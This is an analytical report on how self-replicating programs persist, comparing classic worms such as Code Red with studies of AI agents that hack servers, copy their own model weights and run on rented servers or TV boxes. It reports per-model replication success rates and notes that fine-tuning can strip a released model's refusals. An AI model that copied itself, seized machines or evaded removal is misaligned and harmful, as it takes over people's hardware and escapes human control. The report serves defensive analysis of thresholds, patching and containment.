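# Infection or purchase: two models of how self-copying AI agents multiply, and when they persist

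## What it takes for copies of a program to persist

A self-replicating program makes working copies of itself, each of which can make more. The copies may die out within days or persist for years, depending on how fast new ones appear and existing ones disappear. Programs differ a good deal in what they need to make a new copy, as two examples show.

On the evening of 2 November 1988, somebody released a program onto the Internet, which then linked some 60,000 computers. The program gathered information about other machines on the network, broke into them through flaws in their standard software and started a copy of itself on each. The copies did the same. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reports that it reached thousands of machines and disrupted normal work for days. Spafford calls it a worm, a program that runs independently and can send a "fully working version of itself"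 to other machines. The worm's copies ran on other people's computers without paying for them, and a new copy needed only a machine that an existing copy could reach and that still had one of the flaws. Worms can now carry a language model, and Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish those that people release on purpose from AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative.

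*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a program that multiplies by renting servers rather than breaking into them. Each copy runs on a server rented at €98 for 30 days, holds a Bitcoin wallet and distributes Creative Commons videos, a service viewers are supposed to pay for. Every twelve hours it checks its funds. If it could pay for a new copy and still have about 90 days of rent left, it rents a second server, installs its own code there and sends the new copy 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin.

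Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace. In one run, the first copy received €10,000 and no copy earned anything. The fleet grew to 33 copies within 25 days, produced no more, and had died out by day 153. In a second run, with simulated income, there were 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 days, and the fleet mostly stayed between 40 and 80 copies. The researchers set this income at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments never arrived. The second run is therefore good evidence that the copying machinery works, but it did not test whether real viewers would pay enough.

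EternalSeedBox follows fixed rules, but an AI agent could take its place. A self-funding agent is an AI agent that pays its running costs from its own income, lawful or not. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at expected revenue that covers the agent's model calls, tools, servers and fees.

People call both the worm and EternalSeedBox self-replicating, but they reproduce in different ways. The worm multiplies by contact-driven spread, in which each new copy requires reaching and taking over a vulnerable machine. EternalSeedBox needs money for its next copy, which makes it an example of bought reproduction, in which the population uses money or compute it has earned to make each new copy.

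### Births, deaths and the threshold

A replicator is a program that causes more working copies of itself to exist, each able to do the same. Let N be the number of copies alive. A birth increases N by one, and a death decreases it by one.

The removal rate, δ, is the chance per day that somebody shuts a copy down, cleans it off a machine or bans its account. A copy can also die by running out of money, but δ excludes this risk, which depends on income and costs and so needs its own terms. In both EternalSeedBox runs, copies died only because their leases expired, so δ was effectively zero. Copies of the 1988 worm had no bills, so they could not run out of money.

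For a replicator that cannot run out of money, the simplest model needs only one more number: b, the births per copy per day. Then

dN/dt = (b − δ)N

The population gains bN copies a day and loses δN. If b and δ stay constant, the population changes exponentially, from N(0) to N(0)·e^((b − δ)t) after t days. Doubling the population doubles both births and deaths, so its size doesn't affect whether it grows.

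The same comparison works for a single copy. At a constant removal rate δ, a copy lasts 1/δ days on average. It produces b copies a day, so it produces an average of b/δ copies before its removal. This average is its reproduction number. The persistence threshold is where expected births equal expected deaths, which in this model means b = δ, or a reproduction number of 1. Qu and colleagues likewise state that a lineage of AI agents persists when its spawn rate exceeds the takedown rate.

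Suppose defenders remove a tenth of all copies each day, so δ = 0.10 and a copy lasts ten days on average. If each copy produces 0.12 new ones a day, the reproduction number is 1.2. A hundred copies become about 182 after 30 days, and the population doubles roughly every 35 days. If each copy instead produces 0.08 a day, which is four fewer new copies a day per hundred, the reproduction number is 0.8. A hundred copies then shrink to about 55 after 30 days and 14 after 100 days.

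A population below the threshold can still do harm before it dies out. With a reproduction number of 0.8, one founder has on average 0.8 children, 0.64 grandchildren and so on, for a total of five copies including the founder. A hundred founders would produce about 400 more copies.

The theory comes from the study of living populations. Kendall, in *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (1948), credits William Feller with treating constant birth and death rates per head in 1939, and solves the general case in which both rates change over time. The rates for programs also change, because defenders learn and incomes fluctuate. Growth over a period then depends on the sum of the daily differences between b and δ, so a population can survive a month in which deaths outpace births if growth in other months makes up for the loss.

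The exponential formula gives an average, and small populations often stray far from it. Even above the threshold, a single founder's line dies out with probability δ/b, a standard result that *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) derives for constant rates. In the growing example above, that probability is 0.10/0.12, or 83 per cent, so five releases in six would die out even though the program is capable of sustained growth.

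With ten founders, the chance of extinction falls to about 16 per cent, because all ten lines have to fail. *On the stochastic engine of transmittable diseases in exponentially growing populations* (2021) gives the general formula for this chance as (δ/b) raised to the number of founders. At or below the threshold, extinction is eventually certain, even at a reproduction number of exactly 1, where the equation gives a constant population. Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin use this case in *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* to show how misleading the average can be.

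The rule for several founders assumes that copies survive or fail independently, which is often untrue of programs. Every EternalSeedBox node installs updates from the same code repository, so one bad update could stop all the nodes at once, however many there were.

A steady population is not necessarily above its threshold either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a model of attackers drawn to a software vulnerability, adds a constant outside inflow to the birth-death equation. If somebody launches one fresh copy a day in the shrinking example, where b = 0.08 and δ = 0.10, the population settles at about 50 copies, because 50 copies lose one more a day than they produce. It stays there only while the launches continue. The first EternalSeedBox run is a related case, because the operator's €10,000 paid for all 25 days of its rapid growth.

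### What counts as one copy

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what N counts. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) calls each member of an AI population a unit and defines it as an active AI system. A system joins the population when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add more units. Copying a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), acquiring compute, or moving or restarting a system adds a unit only if the result is another active system that can help add more. A controller and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system.

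Counting either new processes or infected machines would give the wrong number of copies of the 1988 worm. The worm regularly restarted itself as a new process and ended the old one, so a count of new processes would record births when the number of copies had not changed. A count of machines would be too low, because some computers ran many copies at once, each looking for new targets. Copies normally checked for another copy on the same computer so that one of the two would quit, but one in seven skipped the check.

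A rented server can also keep running after its copy has left the population. When an EternalSeedBox node has less than two days of rent left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest node it can find and halts its decision loop. It goes on distributing videos until the lease ends, but it can no longer help make another copy. A node that only lacks the money for a child still counts as part of the population, because its decision loop is running and it may still receive income. These childless copies belong in the average, and including them lowers the reproduction number.

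Crawley and Tanaka also count existing AI systems that the population recruits, which is broader than the definition of a replicator. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, are stricter and require a "complete, functional replica", with model weights, application code and the environment they run in. In one of their experiments, language-model agents had to keep an overloaded online service responsive and could start replicas to do so. One model, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct, started 66 replicas across ten trials, and in every trial it started more than the task needed. This is evidence of a tendency to overshoot, but it does not give a reproduction number, because the measure does not include whether any replica started others. Qu and colleagues also distinguish reproduction from mere scaling by requiring that a new instance can itself earn, adapt and reproduce.

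### What sets the birth rate

The birth-death equation does not determine the value of b. For agents that work independently, Crawley and Tanaka calculate b as the number of units a successful attempt adds, multiplied by the chance of success and divided by the time an attempt takes. They treat separately the case in which collaboration makes success more likely as the population grows. The formula applies equally well to a worm and a self-funding agent, but their success depends on different things.

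A worm's attempts to infect machines succeed when they reach vulnerable ones. During the 1988 outbreak, logs at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempts over twelve hours, but none of the machines there was susceptible, so the attempts produced no new copies. At Purdue University, the worm reinfected machines after a patch to their mail software, because it had other ways in.

EternalSeedBox's scarce resource is money beyond what a copy needs for its own rent. The program's rules also matter. Each node inherits, with small random changes, a setting for how large a reserve it must keep after paying for a child. While income flowed, the half of the nodes with lower settings produced 0.0294 births per node per day, compared with 0.0198 for the more cautious half. When income stopped, the cautious nodes died slightly faster, at 0.0088 per day compared with 0.0066, although Dogariu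 and Pouwelse had expected them to survive better. The pauses in income were short, which may be why the larger reserves did not help.

These differences affect which defenses work. A defender can bring a reproduction number of 1.2 down to 1 by cutting b by a sixth or raising δ by a fifth. Removing copies faster raises δ for either kind of program, provided that defenders can find the copies. How to cut b depends on what sets it for a given program. A patch that closes every flaw a worm uses stops new infections even before anyone cleans an infected machine, but it does nothing to a program that rents its servers lawfully. Cutting off that program's income stops it from renting servers once it has spent its reserves, but doesn't affect a worm that runs on stolen computing time.

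## How worm models work: each new copy needs a vulnerable machine

A patch can stop a worm from spreading because the worm's birth rate, b, depends on how many vulnerable machines its copies can find. The simplest model describes a worm that picks its targets at random, as Code Red did in July 2001.

Code Red broke into computers running Microsoft's web server software, through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about three weeks earlier. Each infected machine ran 99 parallel threads that generated random internet addresses and tried to infect whatever they found there. The worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*.

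### From random probes to a threshold

In the model, each infected machine counts as one copy. It sends η probes a day, where a probe is one attempt to infect one address. There are Ω addresses in total, and S of them belong to machines that are vulnerable and not yet infected. Every address is equally likely to come up, so a probe finds a new victim with probability S/Ω. The number of births per copy per day is therefore

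b = ηS/Ω

*An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks* (2008) derives the same rate. The formula does not account for two probes hitting the same target, but this hardly matters early in an outbreak.

Dividing this by the removal rate gives the reproduction number:

b/δ = ηS/(Ωδ)

Setting this to 1 gives the number of vulnerable machines at which births just equal deaths:

S* = δΩ/η

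The worm declines when there are fewer than S* vulnerable machines. This threshold rises if defenders remove copies faster or if the worm has more addresses to search, and it falls if the worm probes faster.

Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, simulated Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines and about six probes a second from each copy. The internet's addressing system at the time allowed 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so roughly one probe in 11,930 would find a vulnerable machine. At six probes a second, each copy would infect a new machine every 33 minutes, or about 43 a day. If copies last one day on average (δ = 1), the reproduction number is 43 and the threshold is about 8,300 vulnerable machines. A worm that starts as a single copy would then die out by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

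Zou and colleagues derived the six probes a second from a growth rate of 1.8 new infections an hour, which Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) had fitted to Code Red's traffic in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, so it is not an independent measurement. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes a second. At that speed the formula gives about 80 new infections a day, nearly twice the fitted rate, and the threshold drops to about 4,500. Part of the gap may come from machines that were switched off, because many of the infected computers seem to have been office desktops, and fewer targets were online at any one moment than over the whole day. Code Red was far above its threshold with either figure.

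A simulation by Staniford and colleagues tests the derivation more cleanly, because they chose the probe rate themselves. With ten probes a second and 300,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives 2.5 new infections an hour for each infected machine. The simulated worm's growth fitted a rate of 2.6.

The threshold varies widely between worms. Slammer, which spread in January 2003, at first sent about 4,000 probes a second from each infected machine. At that rate, if each copy lasted a day, about 12 vulnerable machines would be enough to keep it going. The size of the address space can matter just as much. The newer addressing system, IPv6, has 2^128 addresses, and Zou and colleagues point out that random probing would be futile there. A worm would have to find its targets some other way.

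Several worms have improved on probing addresses at random. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, sent seven out of eight probes to addresses near its own, where similar machines were more likely to be. The 1988 worm collected addresses from the machines it infected. Staniford and colleagues also describe a worm that starts with a list of 10,000 to 50,000 machines that are probably vulnerable. If a tenth of them are, one probe in ten succeeds while the list lasts, compared with one in 11,930 for Code Red. The list also gets the worm quickly past the stage at which a few unlucky removals could end it. For all these worms, S/Ω no longer gives the chance that a probe succeeds, but each new copy still requires a vulnerable machine.

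### How a worm uses up its targets

A worm can't keep growing at its initial rate, because every infection removes a target. Let V be the number of vulnerable machines at the start and N the number of copies, as before. If no machine is ever cleaned or patched, S = V − N, and

dN/dt = (η/Ω)(V − N)N

Staniford and colleagues used this same model with different symbols. Growth is almost exponential while N is small. When half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the probes that would once have succeeded hit machines that already have a copy, so each copy produces new ones at half the original rate. The curve flattens as N approaches V.

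The equation doesn't include deaths, so it has no threshold. Even a worm with very few targets would eventually infect all of them. The model suits the first hours of a fast outbreak, when deaths make little difference, but we can't use it to predict whether a worm will persist.

Code Red's return on 1 August tested whether the birth rate follows the number of targets. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July and start again at the beginning of the next month, and machines with wrong clocks kept it running in between. This time its birth rate was 0.7 new infections an hour rather than 1.8. The code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of its July level.

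Direct counts suggest a smaller fall in the number of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 machines every day from among those infected in July, and only 32 per cent had the patch when the worm returned. They also saw about 275,000 addresses spreading the worm on the first day of the second outbreak, roughly three quarters of the July figure. Patching reduced the number of targets, but the growth rate fell by more than these counts imply, so something else probably slowed the worm too.

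### What happens to a machine after cleaning

Once the model includes removal, its long-run outcome depends on whether a cleaned machine can catch the worm again.

Suppose first that it can't, because whoever cleaned the machine also patched it. Epidemiologists call this a susceptible-infected-recovered model, or SIR. Its equations are

dS/dt = −(η/Ω)SN

dN/dt = (η/Ω)SN − δN

The number of copies rises only while the number of vulnerable machines, S, is above the threshold S*. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) takes this result from the epidemic model of Kermack and McKendrick. The model adds no vulnerable machines, so S can only fall, and once it drops below S*, the number of copies declines for good.

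Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the number of copies at any stage, for an outbreak that starts with very few:

N = V − S + S*·ln(S/V)

In the Code Red example, the number of copies peaks at about 320,000, when 8,300 vulnerable machines are left. So many copies are probing that the worm then infects those machines too. After that, copies are only removed, and the last one disappears after about two weeks.

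An outbreak near the threshold leaves most vulnerable machines uninfected. With 10,000 vulnerable machines at the start, the reproduction number is about 1.2. If the outbreak takes off, it infects about 3,200 machines and then dies out, because the roughly 6,800 that are still vulnerable are too few to keep the worm going.

Now suppose that cleaning removes the copy but leaves the flaw. The machine goes straight back to being a target. This is a susceptible-infected-susceptible model, or SIS, in which S = V − N at all times and

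dN/dt = (η/Ω)(V − N)N − δN

If V is above S*, the number of copies settles at N = V − S*, where births equal deaths. The table compares the two cases for copies that last a day on average and send six probes a second.

| | 360,000 machines vulnerable at the start | 10,000 machines vulnerable at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reproduction number | 43 | 1.2 |
| Cleaned machines become immune | The worm infects practically all of them, then dies out | The worm infects about 3,200, then dies out |
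| Cleaned machines become vulnerable again | The worm settles at about 351,700 copies | The worm settles at about 1,700 copies |

At the steady level the reproduction number is exactly 1, but here the supply of vulnerable machines helps stabilize the population. If the number of copies happens to drop, more machines are vulnerable, and each remaining copy finds new ones to infect faster. Chance could still end the worm, but for a large population this would take an extremely long time.

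Kephart and White, two IBM researchers who began publishing models of computer viruses in 1991, assumed that a cured machine could catch the virus again immediately. Because viruses then travelled mostly on shared disks, they also assumed that a machine could infect only its neighbours, rather than any other machine, and modelled these connections as random networks, grids and tree-like hierarchies. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) compared such models with incidents in a large group of personal computers. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which local exchange of software could explain.

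Zou and colleagues object that models of a single worm should not assume a machine can be reinfected immediately, because a machine that someone has cleaned or patched will usually be immune to that worm. Whether it is immune depends on how it lost its copy. Code Red lived only in memory, so restarting a computer removed the worm but left the flaw open. Moore and colleagues report that on 19 July the worm was probing so heavily that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. A realistic model of Code Red therefore needs to return restarted machines to the vulnerable group and remove successfully patched ones from it.

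A worm can also persist if people keep connecting new vulnerable machines, even when every cleaned machine becomes immune. Suppose 500 such machines appear each day and copies still last one day. The model then has a steady state with 500 copies and 8,300 uninfected vulnerable machines. If the worm spread faster, fewer machines would remain uninfected, but there would still be 500 copies because that number depends on the arrival rate.

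Worms did persist in practice. Nimda, another worm from 2001, was still spreading months after its release, and Code Red returned every month. Staniford and colleagues could not explain why Code Red gained strength with each return. Reinfection and newly connected machines would both make Code Red persist, so its persistence alone does not show which was at work.

### Why patching works twice

When defenders patch and clean machines across a network, they remove copies from infected machines and prevent reinfection, which raises δ. They also make uninfected machines unavailable as targets, which lowers S. Both effects reduce the reproduction number, ηS/(Ωδ).

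In the Code Red example, defenders who relied only on faster removal would have to cut a copy's average life from a day to 33 minutes to reach the threshold. Those who relied only on patching in advance would have to protect about 98 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Defenders who did both could reach it by patching 85 per cent and removing copies within about three and a half hours on average.

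Real defenders patched much more slowly. In the survey by Moore and colleagues, the share of patched machines grew by about 1.5 per cent a day in late July. It rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm had returned. If 64 per cent of the targets had been patched before the outbreak and copies had still lasted a day, the reproduction number would have been about 16, still far above the threshold for the worm to spread.

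*Thresholds for virus spread on networks* leaves out the patching of uninfected machines, which is reasonable if patching is much slower than the worm's spread. Code Red's copies initially doubled about every 23 minutes, so patching at 1.5 per cent a day would have made little difference in the first few hours, though it makes a large difference over several weeks.

Zou and colleagues nevertheless argue that countermeasures affected the worm's spread even on the first day. They point out that the standard SIR model removes only infected machines, whereas people also patch uninfected ones, filter traffic and disconnect computers. Their model removes both infected and uninfected machines. It also slows the worm as it spreads, because probes from hundreds of thousands of infected machines could overload routers, so copies can hinder each other even before they run short of targets.

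They tested the idea on a simulated network of a million machines, immunizing infected and uninfected machines at random. The simulated outbreak slowed when about half the machines had been infected, which matched the Code Red counts better than a simulation without these effects. An equation-based version also reproduced the fall in probes during the last hours of 19 July. Staniford and colleagues' model can't produce such a fall because its infected machines never stop probing.

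The two models give different estimates of how many vulnerable servers were left to infect. Staniford and colleagues concluded that Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server online by about 19:00 UTC. In the model by Zou and colleagues, it had infected about 60 per cent. The fall in probes is good evidence that people were removing copies. The 60 per cent estimate is less certain, because Zou and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit the data, and other combinations of patching and congestion might fit about as well. The survey of patched machines doesn't show which estimate is right, because it covered only machines that the worm had already infected.

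Defenders can also limit how many probes an infected machine sends before anyone finds it. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) show that whether a worm dies out depends on the total number of probes each copy sends, not on how fast it sends them. Early in an outbreak, a copy that sends M probes infects MV/Ω machines on average. If that average is at most 1, the worm is certain to die out. For Code Red, this means M can be at most 11,930. A copy that ran for a full day at six probes a second would send about 518,000.

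Sellke and colleagues propose a cap on how many different addresses a computer may contact over several weeks. With a cap of 10,000, they calculate a 99 per cent chance that Code Red would infect fewer than 360 machines in total. The cap would work without anyone identifying the infected machines, and traffic records from a research laboratory suggest that it would rarely affect ordinary users. It would also stop slow worms, which limits on probes per second tend to miss. But the calculation assumes that the worm probes addresses at random. A worm with an accurate list of targets would need far fewer than 10,000 attempts to find vulnerable machines.

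### What a worm doesn't pay for

None of these equations includes money. Some of the assumptions behind that omission are natural for a worm but fail for a program that has to buy its copies.

The models assume that copying uses up none of a worm's resources. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes long, and sending it to another machine used a little of someone else's bandwidth. Infecting one machine did not make a copy less able to infect the next. An EternalSeedBox node, by contrast, has less money after each birth and may have to wait before it can afford another.

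A copy on an infected machine also needs no income, because the machine's owner pays for the electricity, hardware and connection. This can be true even for AI worms that run on the machines they take over. A copy that finds no victims for a month keeps running until somebody removes it.

A worm uses up its targets. An infected machine is no longer available to the next copy, and it becomes available again only if someone cleans it without closing the flaw. Each infection therefore makes further spread harder, even if defenders do nothing. New vulnerable machines may appear, but the worm does not produce them. Vulnerable machines are like the food of a living population, and S* is the level at which that population can just maintain itself.

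Finally, when vulnerable machines become scarce, a worm needs more probes to find one, but it doesn't face a higher price because nobody is selling them. Worms can still interfere with each other. Staniford and colleagues report that Code Red II suppressed Code Red for a time in August 2001, although they could not fully work out how the two interacted. Some sharing was possible, since about 20,000 of the machines that attacked one laboratory over several months had carried two different worms. A worm can also fix the flaw it used to get in, as human intruders often do, which keeps later worms from using it.

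## AI worms that run on the machines they take over

Code Red was small enough to run on almost any computer it could enter. A worm that carries a language model needs much more from its host. The model's weights can take up more than a hundred gigabytes, and running them usually requires a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI computation. An AI worm could use the computers it breaks into for computing power, but many of them can't run its model. Three research groups tested parts of such worms in 2026.

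### Attacks made for each target

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine, suggest a weakness and write an attack. If the attack fails, the model tries another. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and it fits on a single GPU.

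The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and each had at least one planted weakness, such as a known software flaw or a default password. Nobody helped the worm after its release. On average it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Some copies rewrote their own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers inspected the machines directly instead of relying on the worm's logs.

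In the worm models, tailored attacks increase S, the number of vulnerable machines. This worm copied itself to about three fifths of a deliberately varied network, while a worm with one built-in attack could have entered only the machines with that flaw. S can also grow after the worm's release, as new flaws become public. The researchers set up three more machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm the published advisories. Of 67 attacks on these machines, 41 gave the worm full control.

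Patching a single flaw therefore protects fewer machines than it did against Code Red, because a patched machine may have another weakness. Cleaning a machine is also less likely to make it immune, because a copy elsewhere on the network could return with a different attack or a stolen password. This fits the SIS model, in which cleaned machines become targets again. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to be able to retake cleaned machines, but nobody cleaned any during the runs.

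Tailored attacks are slow because each target takes hundreds of calls to the model. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network. Only 44 per cent of attacks gave it administrator access. It then started a working copy on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled, so roughly 39 per cent of attacks produced a copy. In two thirds of the failures, the model had picked a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm spread as far as it did because its copies shared passwords and retried machines that other copies had failed to enter.

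These figures imply a birth rate (b) of about 0.25 new copies per copy per day, averaged over the week, compared with about 43 for Code Red. The AI worm's rate would have been higher at the start, when easy targets were plentiful. At b = 0.25, births equal deaths if copies last four days on average. The experiment can't show whether they would last that long, because nobody was removing them.

### Copying the model as well as the program

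Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for all their simulated networks, so in the week-long runs every copy sent its prompts to a shared pool instead of installing the language model itself. They tested installation separately on machines with real GPUs, where 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

The main task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous AI capabilities, included installing a model. An AI agent had to break into a server through a flaw in its website, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and get the new copy to answer requests. The table gives the results for the first target.

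| Model directing the attack | Weights it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
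| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 attracted the most attention. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the rapid rise from 6 per cent the new part of the study. But the figure is not a rate of self-replication, because the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead. Only the four Qwen models in the table could copy themselves. The Qwen agent that Claude Opus 4.6 left behind succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts.

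Refusals also reduce the birth rate. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B declined the task in 77 of its 124 runs, which brings its success rate down to 7 per cent. For a worm that somebody releases on purpose, the higher success rate that excludes refusals is probably the better guide, since further training can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse.

When the Palisade researchers set copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to attack a second server with a different flaw, 9 per cent of attempts succeeded. At a third stage, 6 per cent of the runs without a refusal succeeded. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and its successors reached Finland and then India, all within 2 hours and 41 minutes.

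That chain shows that several generations are possible, but it does not show that a population would persist. To reach a reproduction number of 1 with a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy would have to attack three suitable servers before its removal. At 6 per cent, it would have to attack about 17. Finding those servers is a bigger obstacle than time, because each replication takes only 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers told each agent where its target was and made sure that the target had enough GPU memory. Outside the laboratory, they expect the main bottleneck to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

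### Which victims add computing power

The worm that Guan and colleagues built can also spread to machines that have no GPU. A copy on such a machine sends its queries to an infected machine that runs the model. The copy can reach new parts of the network and launch attacks from there, but it increases the load on the machines that run the model without adding capacity.

A small extension of the birth-death model shows why this matters. Let M be the number of infected machines that run the model and L the number that don't. Suppose that each machine running the model supplies enough reasoning for α successful takeovers a day, and that a share g of these produces another machine running the model. While targets are plentiful,

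dM/dt = (αg − δ)M

dL/dt = α(1 − g)M − δL

Both birth terms depend on M but not on L. The worm can sustain itself only if αg is greater than δ, however many other machines it infects.

In the simulated company network, 5 of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. Combined with the 69 per cent success rate for installing the model, this puts g at about 0.1. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 2. Each machine running the model then produces 0.2 more a day, so these machines must last at least five days on average for the worm to persist. If defenders find them after four days, the reproduction number is 0.8 and the worm eventually dies out. Before it does, an outbreak that began with ten machines running the model would still take over about 400 others.

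If g is zero, all the reasoning has to come from outside. The worm then gains a fixed number of machines per day, so it grows linearly instead of exponentially. The worm in the week-long runs grew roughly linearly at first, as it would if a fixed pool of computing power were the bottleneck. But this growth could have other causes. For example, copies reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, which limited how many attacks could run at once.

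Guan and colleagues argue that their worm has no single point of failure because copies switch to another GPU machine when one becomes unavailable, but this is true only while at least one such machine remains available. Defenders who secured the five GPU machines would protect only 15 per cent of the network but would deny the worm any new computing power inside it. They would also have to block contact with infected GPU machines elsewhere, which supply the worm's reasoning at the start of the researchers' scenario.

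When an infected machine can run the model, its owner pays much more than Code Red's victims did. According to the Palisade researchers, renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Criminals already steal computing time to make money, but this kind of worm uses it to plan its next attacks. The worm's own running cost, c, stays close to zero, but stealing this much computing power can make removal more likely. A 119-gigabyte transfer or a busy GPU may alert the owner, although both are routine in organizations that work with AI.

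### Running a model on TV boxes

A worm would depend less on GPU machines if cheap household devices could run its model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic that tested this. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

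In another test, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If planning an attack took 300 calls to the model that each produced 300 tokens, the boxes would need 2.7 days for one attack, not counting the time to read the results.

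All 15 boxes together hold one copy of the model, so making another copy would require taking over 15 more. At 2.7 days per box, this would take about 40 days even if every attack succeeded. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to double within days. To grow that fast, a worm would need a smaller model, better hardware, or an attack it could reuse on many identical boxes.

Even a population that doubled in days would grow slowly compared with Code Red, which at first doubled about every 23 minutes. If it doubled every five days with no removals, b would be about 0.14, and defenders could stop its growth by removing about 14 per cent of copies a day. Zhou and Freeman point out that this would be hard because there is no central point to shut off. Owners might also fail to notice that a TV box was infected. *Vo1d rising* (Turing, 2025) describes a network of more than 1.68 million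 Android TVs infected with ordinary malware. In groups of 15, these devices could hold about 112,000 copies of the model, though boxes in different homes would probably work together even more slowly than boxes side by side.

A third experiment tested device-to-device copying on a firewalled network of eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports two caveats from the researchers. The devices had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success against real devices. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small to run it. In the model above, g was therefore zero.

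No experiment combined all the steps, and Saxton quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Zhou and Freeman report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps individually but make mistakes when combining them. The researchers roughly estimate that a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

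### How much the artificial settings matter

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Kurtzer is right that the test on eight devices was not self-replication, because the model directing it never moved. The criticism applies less well to the other two studies, in which agents had to find and exploit weaknesses. In Palisade's study, the Qwen models also copied their own weights.

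The lack of agency matters less when somebody releases a worm on purpose. Code Red had no goals of its own and still infected hundreds of thousands of machines. Agency matters more in judging whether an AI agent would start spreading on its own initiative, which the Palisade researchers did not test. They instructed their agents to replicate, and they cite a 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

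Planted weaknesses are a more serious problem for estimates of the birth rate. Every machine in the simulated company had one, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues reply that they took the weaknesses from lists of flaws that attackers commonly use, and that they wanted to test the worm's reasoning. They acknowledge that the results don't show whether the worm could find scattered targets on a well-protected network.

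A shortage of vulnerable machines would slow this worm more than it slowed Code Red, which lost almost no time when a probe failed. An AI worm may spend hours of computing time on a machine it can't enter. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm spent equally long on each, its birth rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 a day. Copies would then have to last 40 days on average for the population to persist. The birth rate would fall less if the worm learned to give up early on well-protected machines.

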